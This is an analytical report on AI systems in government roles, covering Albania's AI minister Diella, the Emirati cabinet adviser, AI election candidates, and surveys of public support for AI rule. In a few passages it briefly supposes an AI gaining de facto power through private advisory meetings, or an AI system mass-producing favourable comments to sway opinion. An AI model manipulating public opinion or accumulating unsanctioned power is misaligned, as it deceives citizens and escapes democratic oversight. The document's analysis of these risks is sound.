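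### Albania's AI minister

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", began as a chatbot. According to Akin Gump, it launched in January 2025 on the government's e-Albania website, where it helped people find documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

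In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI system, to his new cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that it was to oversee all public procurement contracts and deliver the incorruptible tenders Rama had promised. When he presented it to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged their fists on desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

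The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, also called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over the age of 18, and Diella was an eight-month-old program with no citizenship. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister" and did not give Diella a minister's ordinary powers. On that reading, the title carried no authority of its own, which fits Akin Gump's description of the appointment as symbolic.

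Rama soon announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party. A timeline by ODINT, an online investigation project, dates the announcement to October 2025. The assistants would keep a record of parliamentary sessions, brief members who had missed something and suggest how to answer the opposition.

### The charges against officials at AKSHI

In December 2025, the authorities placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

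These accusations are unproven. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but indicted none of them. In October, the former director was still under investigation and had to report to the special prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* (2026).

The accusations also concern people, not the software, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times notes that pro-Kremlin outlets spread false stories about Diella only weeks before prosecutors announced the real investigation. This timing has made the false stories and the investigation easier to confuse.

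Most of the alleged rigging happened before anyone compared bids, so the prosecutors' account is a useful test of the idea of an incorruptible minister, even if the courts eventually clear everyone. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025) describes how officials set the maximum price for a contract by averaging cost estimates from several companies. The same companies then bid, so they have a reason to estimate high. Suppose a ministry wants servers worth €1 million and three companies each estimate €2 million. A program that scored the bids impartially would give the contract to the lowest bidder, perhaps at €1.9 million, and the public would still pay nearly double what the servers are worth.

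Prosecutors also allege that officials required security clearances in tenders without good reason, so that only favoured companies could compete. One of these tenders was for the Civil Aviation Authority, and the court that ordered two arrests noted that the authority's data were not classified. A program that applied the tender's rules correctly would still have rejected every company without a clearance, which is the result a corrupt official would have wanted.

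An AI minister could catch such tricks if it also set the price limits and entry rules. It could compare the €2 million estimate with what other countries pay for similar servers. But it would need powers well beyond scoring bids, which would make it more valuable to anyone who gained control of it.

The most violent allegation concerns a businessman who had appealed against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders. Prosecutors suspect that in August 2025 kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew. Diella, as a program, cannot be frightened, but similar threats could stop people from complaining about its decisions. It would then have no appeals to consider, and its record would look better than it was.

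### What Diella decides and who controls it

AKSHI, the agency that operates Diella, answers to Prime Minister Rama. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, a blog post very critical of Rama, says the prime minister's office has directly controlled the agency since 2017. By Kokotajlo's prediction test, the way to predict what Diella will do is to study Rama's government.

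More than a year after Diella's appointment, ministers were still describing its main job as a future task. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an Albanian government news release, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. She was speaking at the signing of an agreement between the United Nations' project office and the state's central purchasing body. The target must be autumn 2027, because the head of the purchasing body, who signed for the state, took up the post only in June 2026, according to Faktor.al's *Rama çon drejtor të tenderave njeriun e tij* (2026).

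In November 2026, Rama told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI, as 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026) reports. A week later, Diella's avatar presented a new central purchasing system in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). At the same event, Rama announced a second AI assistant, Gjoni. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* (2026) quotes him as hoping that once the two are "much more" in command of the process, people will accept that the winning bidders won fairly. Losing bidders would be able to check the paperwork page by page.

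Some reports describe Diella as already having a larger role. VloraNews' *Rama zgjeron "ekipin" virtual* (2026) says it is involved in procurement, which could mean anything from answering bidders' questions to choosing winners. None of these reports identifies a contract that Diella awarded. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

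Albania has also kept human ministers in charge of fighting corruption, the problem Diella was supposed to solve. In October 2026, Albanian Daily News' *Albania to Establish Ministry of Public Administration Next Week, Rama Says* (2026) identified Adea Pirdeni as the minister of state for this work. So Diella is an adviser to people who use the website and a figurehead in the cabinet. If the government meets its target, Diella may go beyond these roles in 2027, depending on whether officials can refuse its choice of winner.

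### An advisory seat in the Emirati cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal agencies and state-owned companies.

This formally makes the system an adviser, though it could come to rule in practice, like the president's adviser in the earlier example. It would be better placed than Diella to gain power this way, because it would advise on all government policy and be included in meetings with the people who make it. Cabinets also meet in private, which would hide the change from outsiders.

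### Candidates

AI systems have also appeared in election campaigns, usually alongside a human whose name could go on the ballot. In a blog post for the European Consortium for Political Research, Vuković calls SAM the first virtual politician. Nick Gerritsen created SAM in New Zealand in 2017 and presented it as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders, but it never appeared on a ballot. Promoters of Alisa, an assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, promised a political system built on rational decisions and clear algorithms, but Alisa was not among the eight candidates in Russia's 2018 presidential election.

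In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, as the human proxy for a humanoid robot. The campaign posters showed a robot, but Matsuda would have become mayor if the campaign had won. According to Vuković, the AI was supposed to analyse residents' opinions and requests and design policies to benefit most of them. Matsuda received about 4,000 votes, roughly 9 per cent, and came last of three candidates.

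A chatbot called Leader Lars leads Denmark's Synthetic Party, which registered in May 2022. The artists' collective Computer Lars designed the chatbot, and anyone can talk to it on Discord. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in that year's parliamentary election and fell far short. A human member would have taken any seat it won. The party is partly a work of art, so its failure to get on the ballot is weak evidence of what Danes think of AI government.

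In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the constituency of Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes, about 0.3 per cent. Voters could discuss policies with an AI version of Endacott at any hour. Local volunteers would then rate the resulting proposals, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament for whatever they supported. The AI's job was to collect and summarise opinions, so the volunteers would have had more power than the machine. (Whoever wrote the software could still have influenced which proposals they saw.)

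Victor Miller went much further in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Miller ran for mayor in the August 2024 primary and promised that a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) would make all the decisions, while Miller would attend the meetings and sign the papers. Miller received 327 of about 11,000 votes. VIC ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI closed Miller's account during the campaign because its rules did not allow that use. As mayor, Miller would therefore have depended on a company that could switch VIC off and that Cheyenne's voters could not hold to account.

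In September 2025 a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would replace its founder as leader. The party had run dozens of candidates that summer without winning a seat. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who had won the party's leadership contest, would be its formal leader and act as the AI's assistant. The AI was expected to help decide how the party used its resources, but not to direct its members' political activities.

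These results say little about how a capable AI would do in an election. Most of the candidates were outsiders with little money, and outsiders often get very few votes without any help from a chatbot. (Surveys are better evidence of how many people want AI to replace politicians.)

### Vuković's comparison with populism

Vuković argues that chatbot politicians have a lot in common with populism, which divides society into a corrupt elite and a good people. The chatbots' promoters say human politicians are selfish and incompetent, while a machine is neutral and serves everyone. Matsuda, for example, called humans corrupt and "stupid". The developers also present themselves as outsiders with clean reputations, and say their systems can bypass the institutions the elite controls and give power back to the people.

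A chatbot can also appear close to voters in a way no human politician can, because it can talk to thousands of people at once, at any hour, and adapt its language to each of them. Vuković thinks this helps it seem like the voice of ordinary people even though it isn't one of them.

Matsuda suggested that people might eventually not need elections, because AI would detect the political will of everyone in the country in real time. If Revel and Pénigaud are right that no method simply records existing preferences, the AI would help create the political will it was meant to detect.

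Vuković gives two examples to show that chatbots are not neutral. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist expressions in less than a day. Vuković also cites research that found ChatGPT leaned left and would most likely have voted for the Greens in Germany and the Netherlands. Both examples are old, and neither shows that chatbots are populist, since a biased system could just as easily defend existing institutions. Vuković's argument is more convincing about what promoters say than about how their systems would govern.

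It also fits some cases better than others. AI Steve relied on volunteers to rate policies, which at least let them disagree. In Albania, the prime minister who contrasted an honest machine with corrupt officials led the government that employed those officials. A leader who has held power for years can use such a machine to look like an outsider.

### Who may hold office, who signs and who is liable

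The laws on who may hold office were written for people. Albania's rules for ministers are one example, and Britain's requirement that parliamentary candidates be at least 18 and have a qualifying citizenship is another. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, argued that VIC could not run for mayor of Cheyenne because it was not a qualified voter. Local officials left Miller on the ballot because he was a qualified voter. The law therefore kept VIC from becoming mayor but did not stop a mayor from doing whatever VIC recommended.

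A government decision usually needs the signature of someone with the legal power to make it. If Diella picked the winner of a road contract, the contract would still need an official's signature on behalf of the state. The official would be a check on Diella if they could refuse to sign, but if the law required them to sign, they would be responsible for a choice they could not change.

It is harder to make a machine legally liable than to give it an official title. A state can fine or imprison a minister who takes a bribe, but a program has no money or freedom to lose. People who believe an AI official has wronged them must therefore find a human or an institution to sue. For example, the actor Anila Bisha took the government to court in 2026, alleging that it had used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

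Rama has come to defend a similar principle. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no machine has democratic legitimacy and no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He added that every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it. A procurement system run entirely by AI, which he promoted in Paris six weeks later, could satisfy this principle if the named person could overrule the AI, rather than only take the blame for its decisions.

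A parliament could change all these rules, although some changes would require amending the constitution. But it could also give an AI power without letting it hold office. A law requiring every public contract to go to the bidder Diella scored highest would make Diella's output binding, even if Diella lost its title the same day. Rules about who may be a minister are therefore a poor defence against an AI decider, and people would be better protected by rules about which decisions a human must be able to refuse.

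### Whether any of them is an AI decider

The table sorts the cases by what the AI does, or would have done if its campaign had succeeded.

| AI system | Date | Votes | Who holds or would have held the power | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Minister since September 2025 | Appointed | Rama and his officials | Figurehead |
| 83 assistants, Albania | Announced October 2025 | None | Members of parliament | Adviser |
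| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Announced for January 2026 | Appointed | Ministers | Adviser |
| SAM, New Zealand | 2017 | Not on the ballot | No human candidate | Figurehead |
| Alisa, Russia | 2018 | Not on the ballot | No human candidate | Figurehead |
| Robot candidate, Tama | April 2018 | About 4,000 | Matsuda | Adviser, or decider if Matsuda always obeyed |
| Leader Lars, Denmark | 2022 | Not on the ballot | Human party members | Figurehead |
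| AI Steve, Britain | July 2024 | 179 | Endacott, following volunteers | Adviser |
| VIC, Cheyenne | August 2024 | 327 | Miller | Decider for one office |
| Path to Rebirth's AI, Japan | September 2025 | Not a candidate | Okumura and party members | Figurehead and adviser |

None of these systems is an AI decider for a whole society. VIC came closest in intention, because Miller promised to accept whatever it decided. If he had won and kept the promise, VIC would have made all the mayor's decisions. But Cheyenne's council and the state of Wyoming would have kept their own powers, and Miller could have stopped obeying VIC at any time.

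Albania's AI parliamentary assistants are classed as advisers, but they could become more powerful than Diella. The Socialists hold 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. If all 83 members voted as their assistants recommended, and the assistants were copies of one system, that system would decide which laws passed. Members would still have the right to vote, and there would be no AI minister for a court to rule on. But Socialist members already tend to vote as their party's leaders ask, so the system would have real power only if the leaders followed its advice too. If the leaders wrote its instructions instead, the assistants would mostly be a new way for them to tell members how to vote.

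## Public support for replacing politicians with AI

Very few people have voted for AI candidates, but in some surveys about half of respondents would give an AI seats in parliament. In others, fewer than one in 20 want an AI to decide for them. The surveys used different samples, but much of the difference in results comes from the questions they asked.

### IE University's polls of 2019 and 2021

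In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that a quarter of them would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) quotes milder wording, with a quarter of respondents in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country" and no mention of politicians. Someone could agree with that and still expect elected ministers to make most of the decisions.

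In a 2021 IE University survey, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. Support ranged from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain. König (2022), who describes the survey question in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, advises caution because people who are fed up with politics may simply have wanted a smaller parliament. The proposal also falls well short of an AI decider, since an AI with, for example, 50 of 300 seats would lose whenever the other members united against it.

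Both polls are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, and most respondents had probably never talked to a capable AI system.

### The Global Dialogues and the 58 per cent figure

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants the public to have more say over AI, regularly surveys about 1,000 people around the world in its Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, also by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a similar figure of 38 per cent for the sixth round.

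These participants are not typical of the world's population, so the result does not show that 37 per cent of people worldwide prefer AI to politicians. The organisation recruits participants online, and two thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. It warns that the exercise is not a nationally representative poll.

Some publications misstate a larger figure from the same project. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* states that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and the organisation's *Democracy and AI* states that 58 per cent think AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. But the project asked people how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, as the organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains. In the fourth round, 58 per cent said they trusted their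 chatbot to do so and 28 per cent said the same of elected officials, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

We can't work out from two separate percentages how many people would choose the chatbot over the official. The share of participants who trusted only the chatbot could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted a chatbot, to 58 per cent, if nobody trusted both. When the project compared the two directly, the figure was 37 or 38 per cent.

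Even that figure greatly overstates how many people want an AI to rule them. The ninth round also included a question about how people would most like their community to make decisions, and only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf. So about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better than their representatives must have preferred something else. Half of all participants chose an AI that would help them understand the issues but leave the decision to them. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another person to decide for them. Many participants therefore seem to dislike handing decisions to anyone.

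### American polls from 2025 and 2026

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) contains the survey question closest to rule by an AI decider. Of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, 41 per cent said that if AI continued to improve, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed.

The question began with a statement that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, which gave respondents a reason to agree before they had heard the proposal. It did not mention any risk or specify who would control the AI. In two further questions with similar introductions, 36 per cent would let an AI determine people's rights, and 35 per cent would let it control all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Support for AI control of the militaries was only six points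 lower than support for AI making most policy, which suggests that some respondents were reacting to the general idea of AI in charge rather than to the particular proposal.

The result also comes from one age group. In that group, support for AI control of policy was 46 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025).

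Americans of all ages express more doubt when asked about the qualities a ruler would need. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring and found that only 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Somewhat more, 32 per cent, trusted it to make unbiased decisions, but that is still a minority, even though impartiality is supposed to be one of the main attractions of AI rule.

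Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 27 per cent of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Around half would not use it in those decisions at all. Some regular users evidently do not want AI to govern them.

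### Helping politicians or replacing them

In *Democracy by algorithm*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) tested the effect of wording by asking the same people about two uses of AI. They surveyed representative samples in Britain and Japan in November 2024, and analysed complete answers from 990 and 2,117 people respectively. Respondents rated their support for AI helping parliamentarians make better decisions, and for "AI or robots" making politicians' decisions for them, on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

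In Britain, the average score was 2.12 for AI or robots helping and 1.40 for them deciding. Nearly four in five Britons gave the lowest possible score to AI or robots deciding. The gap was smaller in Japan, where the averages were 2.48 and 2.21. Even helping scored below the midpoint in both countries. The word "robots" may have put some people off, since it suggests a physical machine sitting in parliament.

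König found a similar pattern in a German survey of 1,115 people, who rated six uses of AI, each giving it more power than the last. Only routine administrative work scored above the midpoint. Support was lowest for letting AI make politicians' decisions or stand for election, with about 10 per cent of respondents at the midpoint or above. By comparison, 45 per cent of Germans accepted IE University's proposal for fewer parliamentarians. König had introduced the subject with real examples of AI assisting or replacing professionals, which might have been expected to raise support.

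People may support giving AI a share of power without realising how large that share is. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians three quarters. If these weights worked like votes, the AI would win whenever more than a third of the politicians agreed with it, so it would decide nearly every question in a closely divided parliament.

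The table shows how much the answers depend on the proposal.

| Survey | People asked | Proposal or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | AI makes important national decisions | 25% in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | Europeans | Fewer parliamentarians, with their seats going to AI | 51% in favour |
| König | 1,115 Germans | AI takes politicians' decisions or stands for election | About 10% at or above the midpoint |
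| Pickering and colleagues | 990 Britons | AI or robots decide for politicians | Nearly 80% do not support it at all |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 US likely voters under 40 | AI controls most public policy | 41% in favour |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | AI could decide better than representatives | 36.6% agree |
| Collective Intelligence Project | The same people | AI decides community matters for them | 3.7% choose this |

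### When people are told that the AI is better

Most of these questions leave people to guess how good the AI would be, so someone might say no only because they expect it to make mistakes. A few pollsters have ruled out that reason. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, asked participants to assume that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One common reason was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

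For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), researchers asked 3,010 adults in ten countries whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss. Nine in ten chose the human, including at least 84 per cent in every country. People may judge a boss differently from a government, for example because they want a boss who can sympathise with them or bend a rule.

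Americans seem to feel the same way about medicine. Most would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate (Quinnipiac University, 2026). This is a weaker objection, because people who want a human involved may still be willing to follow the AI's reading.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich in which people consistently saw decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate, but were more accepting of AI that supported human decision-makers. König reports that the experiment was about European Union decisions, and that Starke and Lünich concluded that people may find AI unacceptable even if it produces better results.

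Respondents may not fully believe what a pollster asks them to suppose. Someone who has just caught a chatbot inventing a train timetable, for example, may struggle to imagine a flawless AI. But taken at face value, these answers suggest that most people reject premise 6, that whoever decides best should decide. The premise could still be true, but a government could not win these people over just by publishing the AI's test scores.

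### Experiments on what changes people's minds

An ordinary survey can show who supports AI rule but not what caused their support. *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) tested the hypothesis that people like the idea more when a party they oppose is in power. In the summer of 2024, the researchers surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether AI should set the base interest rate, a decision that belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Republican Donald Trump had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Democrat Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could remind people of either president without saying anything false.

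People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they heard that a president from the opposing party had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as an opponent raised support for using AI by over 45 per cent. This estimate covers only people whose view of Powell changed, so the effect on the whole public would be smaller. Powell and the decision were the same in both cases, so support for AI rose only because people thought less of Powell.

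Experience of AI decisions can also make people like them less. In an online experiment on redistributing money by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, but participants rated the human decisions more favourably. A survey that asks about AI rule in advance measures only people's initial preference, not how they would rate the decisions.

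A 2023 field experiment tested whether working under an algorithm changes people's politics. Researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers through an online labour market and surveyed them three times. At random, either an algorithm or a named staff member assigned each worker to a well-paid or poorly paid task. The workers then sorted expert comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to it, or about fashion.

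Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on using AI for public decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps, did not change. They apparently did not connect their own treatment by an algorithm with how a state should use one. Sorting favourable comments about AI, however, made workers slightly more supportive several days later than reading about fashion did, even though a different employer ran the final survey.

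Keeping humans involved usually makes AI more acceptable, but not always. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain to choose between imaginary permit-processing systems with different features. People preferred more human involvement in visa decisions, and also in parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred less human involvement. They may have feared that officials would use their discretion to favour friends.

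Horvath and colleagues found that, besides human involvement, people cared about accuracy, low cost, transparency and a right of appeal, and disliked data sharing and private companies. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's other faults, so putting an official in charge of an inaccurate system would not be enough to win public support.

### Whether support measures distrust of politicians

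Several of the people behind these surveys think support for AI really reflects dissatisfaction with politicians. Diego Rubio of IE University linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments. The Collective Intelligence Project reads its results as a sign of low confidence in human institutions, and the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the Rasmussen poll, blames disillusionment among young people.

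People can agree that AI would decide better than their representatives because they think poorly of their representatives, even if they don't think highly of AI. Someone who rates AI four out of ten and their representative two would agree, while someone who rates AI eight and their representative nine would disagree despite rating AI twice as high. *Ad Machina* provides the best evidence that dislike of whoever is in charge can raise support for a machine.

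But general distrust of government does not explain support for AI well. Pickering and colleagues found that Japanese people who trusted their government more were slightly more favourable to AI deciding for politicians, and that trust made no significant difference in Britain. König expected people with a populist view of democracy to oppose AI in political decisions, and they appeared to, even though promoters of AI candidates may talk like populists, as Vuković argues.

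Both findings can be true, since a person may trust the state's institutions enough to let them use AI and still prefer an AI to a particular official from the other party. People who distrust the state may expect it to misuse the AI. Those who distrust technology companies have a similar reason for doubt, because someone would have to build and maintain an AI decider. In the Global Dialogues, 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them.

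### What support can and cannot justify

Public support is poor evidence that an AI is competent. Most people know AI from chatbots that help them write letters or plan holidays, which reveals little about how well it would run a pension system. In the field experiment, a few favourable comments raised support for days, although no AI had improved. A company that wanted its system to govern, or the system itself, could produce such comments in large numbers.

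Support matters more for consent. If nearly everyone knowingly agreed to rule by an AI, that would partly answer Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, and partly provide the authorisation that Slater requires. No survey has found anything close to that level of agreement. Even in the Rasmussen poll, which had an encouraging introduction and a young sample, more people opposed the proposal than supported it.

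Agreeing with a pollster also has no consequences. About 4,000 people in Tama voted for the AI candidate for mayor in 2018, but *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that it received only 516 votes in 2022. People who accept AI in some legislative seats, or in charge of interest rates, have not agreed to let it run the courts and the army.

The partisan effect creates a further difficulty. Suppose a fifth of each party's voters would accept an AI ruler, but only while the other party held office. Polls might show steady support for decades, even though the supporters would be different people after every change of government. If a country permanently handed over power because of one such poll, many of those who had agreed would have changed their minds by the time their own party would have won an election.
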